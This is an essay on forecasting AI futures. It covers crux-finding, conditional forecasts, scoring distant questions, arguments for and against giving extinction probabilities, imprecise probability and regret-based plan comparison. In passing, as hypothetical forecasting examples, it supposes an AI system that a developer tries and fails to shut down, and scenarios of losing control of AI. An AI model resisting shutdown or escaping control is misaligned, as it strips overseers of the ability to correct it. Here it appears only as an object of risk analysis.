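The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions from a prediction market. Each model proposed a crux, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved when the answer to the crux came out. Even the best models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did only slightly better than a baseline that picked moments at random. More capable models scored higher, so newer ones may do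 better. The test may miss some good cruxes, because traders often move the price in anticipation of an answer before it becomes official.

### Attaching questions to scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, 2020) proposes a way to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write several plausible scenarios, then work backwards from each one to a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would show whether events were heading that way. Forecasters give probabilities for the questions, and planners revise their view of the scenarios as the answers come in.

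For the five scenarios, a cluster might include these invented questions about the first two years after AI can do all cognitive work:

- Does the world economy grow faster than in any year since 1950? A yes would favour scenario A (explosive growth) over B (ordinary growth).
- Do the United States and China let inspectors into each other's data centres? A yes would favour C (strict limits).
- Does a developer try to shut down an AI system and fail for more than a day? A yes would favour D.

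The forecaster should write down how likely each possible answer is under every scenario before she learns the actual answer. Otherwise she can make almost any answer fit the scenario she already prefers.

### If AI research speeds up

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put a short chain of such questions to eight people who forecast AI and ten superforecasters. They first asked about a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress, measured by effective compute, as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

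The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups then assumed that by 2027 AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely changed, rising to 20.5 percent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. They would have learned much less from AI succeeding at day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it.

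Superforecasters and experts disagreed about the next step in the chain. METR asked them about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 percent, and the experts' were all above 18 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' stayed low.

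The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. The medians are fragile because there were so few participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Evidence is not the same as a cause

A conditional forecast doesn't show that one event causes the other. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy would help the Democrats win and then last into 2027.

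The same problem affects forecasts about AI laws. In the invented numbers below, laws reduce the risk of catastrophe whether AI looks dangerous or safe, but governments are much more likely to pass them when AI looks dangerous.

| How AI looks | Chance | Chance of laws | Risk with laws | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Safe | 70% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Across all these futures, the risk is about 16 percent if governments pass the laws and 4 percent if they don't. These numbers can help someone judge which future she is in, because the laws are good evidence that AI looks dangerous. But anyone who read them as a causal forecast would oppose laws that help. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants treated policies as evidence rather than as causes, so their forecasts don't show which policies would reduce the risk.

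One remedy is to compare futures that differ only in the event of interest. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

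### Scoring answers that come too late

We can use cruxes to check a forecaster's predictions about 2030, but not to score her forecast for 2100. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its distant questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If she expects the others to be careful and honest, her best guess of their answer may be close to her own estimate of the truth, so she has a reason to think hard about the question.

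However, it can reward conformity. A forecaster who believes a risk is 10 percent but expects the others to say 1 percent will score better by saying 1 percent. Forecasters who share a mistake can all score well.

Answers about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In its 2025 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute announced as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, an important part of which came from a writer called titotal. According to the correction note in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel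 to choose the rapid scenario.

A predicted share can be very different from a probability. Someone sure that exactly 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23, even though she is certain that most will choose something else. Someone who sees a 51 percent chance that everyone will choose it and a 49 percent chance that nobody will could answer 51, the average share, or 100, the most likely share. The share matches the probability only if she is sure the panel will be unanimous and she reports the average.

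## Choosing between a number, a range and no number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise but worry that governments will use them to restrict what people may do with AI. A government owes the people it restricts an explanation, and a number alone doesn't provide one. If somebody announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence.

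### The case against numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they think all of them fail for extinction by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk by counting past cases. Their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which data they use, which is good enough for their purposes. The proposed comparisons for AI, such as extinct animals and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

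Astronomers can calculate the danger from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin farming. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on a chart. Their written reasons contained plenty of speculation but hardly any quantitative models.

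Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can have a good track record of forecasting extinction, which could otherwise make up for a missing explanation. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, by Brier score, that the first is better.

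A test using only rare events would work much faster. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chances are one in a million. If her forecasts were right, there would be less than a 1 percent chance that none of the events happened, so seeing none happen would be strong evidence that her forecasts were too high. But forecasts of AI extinction can't be tested this way, because there aren't 500 separate cases to score, so the objection holds in practice.

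Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. They cite the selection effect among AI experts and scoring rules that impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. The second reason is weak, because the penalty applies only if the event happens while someone is keeping score. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, but who has to justify a law doesn't affect the size of the risk.

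### What happens without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on it and which laws to pass. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, argue that nobody can support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to make it worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable.

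A choice doesn't reveal an exact probability, though. Someone who buys fire insurance may think the chance of a fire is 1 percent or 5 percent. We learn only that she thinks the risk is high enough to justify the premium.

Leaving the number out can also cause misunderstandings. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. But they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds.

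Words can hide disagreement about AI in the same way. One set of US intelligence guidelines divides the probability scale into seven equal steps and calls the lowest, up to about 14 percent, "remote". In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' medians for an AI-caused catastrophe were about 2 and 12 percent, so both would count as remote.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much such wording reduces accuracy. They took 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions from the IARPA tournament and rounded each to the midpoint of its step. With three steps (low, medium and high), for example, a forecast of 75 percent becomes 83 percent. The table shows how much worse the Brier score became, at the median.

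| Number of equal steps | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their scores were already very good. Still, the results are strong evidence that ordinary political forecasts should be more detailed than "likely" or "unlikely".

These results are much weaker evidence about AI catastrophe. The questions were about topics like elections and economic growth, which have precedents, and forecasters answered them an average of 76 days before they closed. In the lowest of the seven steps, where many estimates of extinction risk fall, rounding slightly improved the median score for forecasters overall, though it still worsened superforecasters' scores. The finest scale that Friedman and colleagues discuss is whole percentages, so their results don't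 show whether anyone can distinguish a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.4 percent.

### Risk and uncertainty

Much of this dispute goes back to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for chances that people can calculate, as with dice, or measure from many similar cases, as with house fires, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed. An insurer can cover a risk by pooling many cases. Knight thought entrepreneurs earn profits by taking on uncertainty, which insurers cannot pool.

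John Maynard Keynes took a similar view in 1937. He wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King defend the distinction in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They object to attaching probabilities to a future whose possible outcomes nobody can list. They want decision-makers to ask what is going on, build the most convincing account they can, invite others to challenge it, and choose a plan that will survive if the account is wrong. This is close to scenario planning, and it allows for the catch-all. But someone still has to judge when an account is convincing enough to act on, and Kay and King's critics see that judgement as an unstated probability.

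The line between risk and uncertainty is also hard to draw. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on how we define the reference class. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but Tetlock suggested that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction by AI far more unusual than any of Tetlock's examples. So the dispute is over how much weight to give a weak comparison.

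People seem to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, because the first makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if red is less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions a more ordinary explanation, that people may suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the urn.

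### A set of priors

Imprecise probability is a middle way between giving one number and giving none. A forecaster keeps a set of priors that fit the evidence and updates each by Bayes' rule. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of blue runs from 0 to 2/3. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion. A range can show the difference between a well-tested coin and complete ignorance, either of which could be described as "50 percent".

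For AI, she might use Freitas-Groff's priors on extinction, which run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If she then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 (an invented figure), the range becomes 0.2 to 80 percent. That range is little help in deciding whether to worry, but it accurately shows how much the result depends on the prior.

A forecaster who gives a range still has to exclude the most extreme priors. If her range starts at 0 to 100 percent, it will stay there after any evidence that could appear whether or not the scenario happens, because it always includes priors so close to 0 or 100 percent that the evidence barely moves them. Deciding where to cut off the range takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a number.

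Evidence can make a range wider. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true. A friend who knows writes "true" and "false" on the two sides of a fair coin, with the correct answer on the heads side, and covers the original markings. Before the toss, the chance of heads is exactly 50 percent. If the coin lands with "true" showing, it has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your probability of heads now runs from 0 to 100 percent. The same happens if it lands with "false" showing. Defenders of imprecise probability accept this result, because whether the side showing is heads depends on a claim you know nothing about.

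### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never need a range. He starts with a case that seems to require one. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you are asked how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Any exact answer looks arbitrary, so suppose you say 10 to 80 percent.

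Elga then describes two bets and offers them to you in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But A is attractive only if the probability of toothpaste is below 60 percent, and B only if it is above 40 percent. Your range extends to both sides of each threshold, so many decision rules would let you refuse A and then refuse B, giving up a sure $5. A person with any single probability would take at least one of the bets.

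You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 45 percent. Elga replies that if no exact probability is reasonable, it is odd for one exact price to be reasonable. You could also refuse A and commit to accepting B. Elga argues that if you care only about money, having refused A should not affect whether B is worth taking.

Bradley and Steele (2014) answer in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the encyclopedia, they consider it legitimate to use even a rule that permits refusing both bets. Other philosophers found a rule that forbids refusing both, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum, but Bradley and Steele point out that that rule gives strange results in other cases.

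The practical lesson for a forecaster is to compare whole plans. Every member of the committee agrees that taking both bets is better than taking neither, so she can rule out refusing both without settling on a number. This doesn't answer Elga's question about why she should stick to the plan once she has decided on A. But his argument concerns perfect rationality and doesn't establish which exact probability the evidence supports, so two people could satisfy him even if one chose 1 percent and the other 40 percent.

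### When the effects of acting are unclear

Even a forecaster who knew the exact risk might not know what to do about it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this cluelessness, and her paper *Cluelessness* (2016) begins with a harmless version. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children are conceived later that day and everything those children go on to do. These effects will probably matter far more than the help itself. But you have no more reason to expect good effects from helping than from walking on, so they cancel out in the calculation.

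An action's possible benefits and harms don't cancel out when there are specific reasons to expect large benefits, specific reasons to expect large harms, and no agreed way to weigh those reasons. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

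Strict limits on AI pose the same problem. They might give researchers time to learn how to control it, or, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they might make catastrophe more likely. On Greaves's account, a person facing this choice has a set of priors, and which action is best depends on which prior she uses. She can choose arbitrarily if an action is permissible whenever it is best on at least one prior, but she has no permissible action if it must be best on all of them. Greaves finds it more promising to say that there is no definite answer about which action is permissible, which captures the discomfort of the choice but gives no guidance.

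She also doubts that the problem is very deep, because choosing a job or deciding whether to have children seems to pose much the same problem, and most people manage to decide. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) instead treats such beliefs as fragile, meaning that more evidence or thought could easily overturn them. A fragile best guess can still guide a decision, especially one that is easy to reverse. It also gives a reason to look for evidence about what a policy would do, as well as how large the risk is.

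### Comparing plans by regret

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for people who can't agree on a forecast. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts start by testing each plan on a computer under a great many sets of assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails, rather than starting with a best estimate of the future. They then improve the plan, often by adding low-cost early steps and signposts that would trigger stronger ones. They use probabilities late in the process, when someone has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter.

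This invented example compares three plans across three of the five scenarios. Each number is a payoff, and the number in brackets is the regret, or how far the plan falls short of the best plan for that scenario.

| Plan | A: fast growth | B: ordinary growth | D: loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 100 (0) | 50 (0) | −200 (200) | 200 |
| Prepare | 90 (10) | 45 (5) | −50 (50) | 50 |
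| Stop | 20 (80) | 30 (20) | 0 (0) | 80 |

"Prepare" is not the best plan in any scenario, but its largest regret is the smallest of the three. A government that wanted to limit its largest regret would choose it without needing any probabilities.

To see how much the probabilities matter, let *p* be the chance of losing control and suppose the other two scenarios are equally likely. The expected payoffs are

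press on: 75(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 75 − 275*p*

prepare: 67.5(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 67.5 − 117.5*p*

stop: 25(1 − *p*)

Pressing on and preparing are equally good when 157.5*p* = 7.5, so preparing is better once *p* passes about 4.8 percent. Stopping is the best plan only when *p* is above about 46 percent.

The sceptics and concerned participants of 2023 fall on opposite sides of the 4.8 percent threshold, with medians of 0.12 and 20 percent for a similar danger. The concerned group could put the risk anywhere from 5 to 46 percent without changing its choice, so it would gain nothing by arguing over 10 or 30 percent. But a forecaster who averages the two groups may get an estimate very close to the threshold. Giving the concerned group a 10 percent chance of being right produced an estimate of 2.1 percent, which favours pressing on, while a 25 percent chance produced about 5.1 percent, which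 just favours preparing.

The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If losing control were ten times as bad under every plan, pressing on would score −2,000 in that outcome and preparing would score −500. Preparing would then become the best choice at a risk of 0.5 percent, and stopping at about 8 percent. The concerned group would want to stop and the sceptics would still want to press on, so there would be no easy compromise. "Stop" would also have the smallest regret.

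A stranger weakness of minimising regret is that adding a plan nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose, with the original payoffs, someone proposes dismantling all the world's computers, which would score −300, 0 and 40 in the three scenarios. Its largest regret is 400, too high for it to be chosen. But it raises the best possible payoff under loss of control from 0 to 40, so the largest regret from preparing rises to 90, while the largest from stopping stays at 80. A government that minimised regret would now choose stopping over preparing. The rule also takes no account of how unlikely a scenario is, so a sufficiently terrible one could determine the choice even at odds of one in a billion. The table is therefore better for finding out what the decision depends on than for making it automatically.

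Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is hard to meet. With no risk, preparing scores 67.5 and pressing on scores 75, so preparing fails the test, as nearly all insurance would. One reader replied that a policy should also be helpful if the risk is high, a test that pressing on would fail.

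RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a real strategy in this spirit in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States neither to race for AGI nor to hold it back, but to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that working on plans together can repair the broken conversation between experts, officials and the public. In the example, sceptics might accept preparation because they would give up only 7.5 points, though they would have to agree on the payoffs first.

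### Which answer to give

A single number is best when forecasters have a scored record on similar questions, as they do for elections and AI benchmarks. It can also be useful without such a record if someone must decide now and the choice depends on whether the probability is above some threshold. In that case the forecaster should give her average over the possibilities she takes seriously, and say what would change it. "About 5 percent, but 2 percent if people who are right about AI's progress are no more likely to be right about its dangers" is far more useful than "5.1 percent".

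A range is better when several defensible methods disagree and the reader may have reasons to prefer one. For scenario D, the forecaster could report 0.7 to 8 percent. She should add that the low figure comes from superforecasters' ratings of Carlsmith's premises and the high one from his own ratings in 2021, and that both cover the period to 2070. Without those sources, readers might take the midpoint as her best guess or assume that the truth almost certainly lies inside the range. If the whole range falls on one side of the threshold, it doesn't need narrowing. This range includes the example's threshold of 4.8 percent, so the choice between pressing on and preparing would depend on which source the reader trusted.

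Scenarios without probabilities work well early in planning, when people are still looking for ways a plan could fail. They also suit the undescribed parts of the catch-all, where any number would be close to arbitrary. They are a poor basis for choosing between plans that each do better in a different future, because officials will weigh the scenarios privately and nobody else can check the weights.
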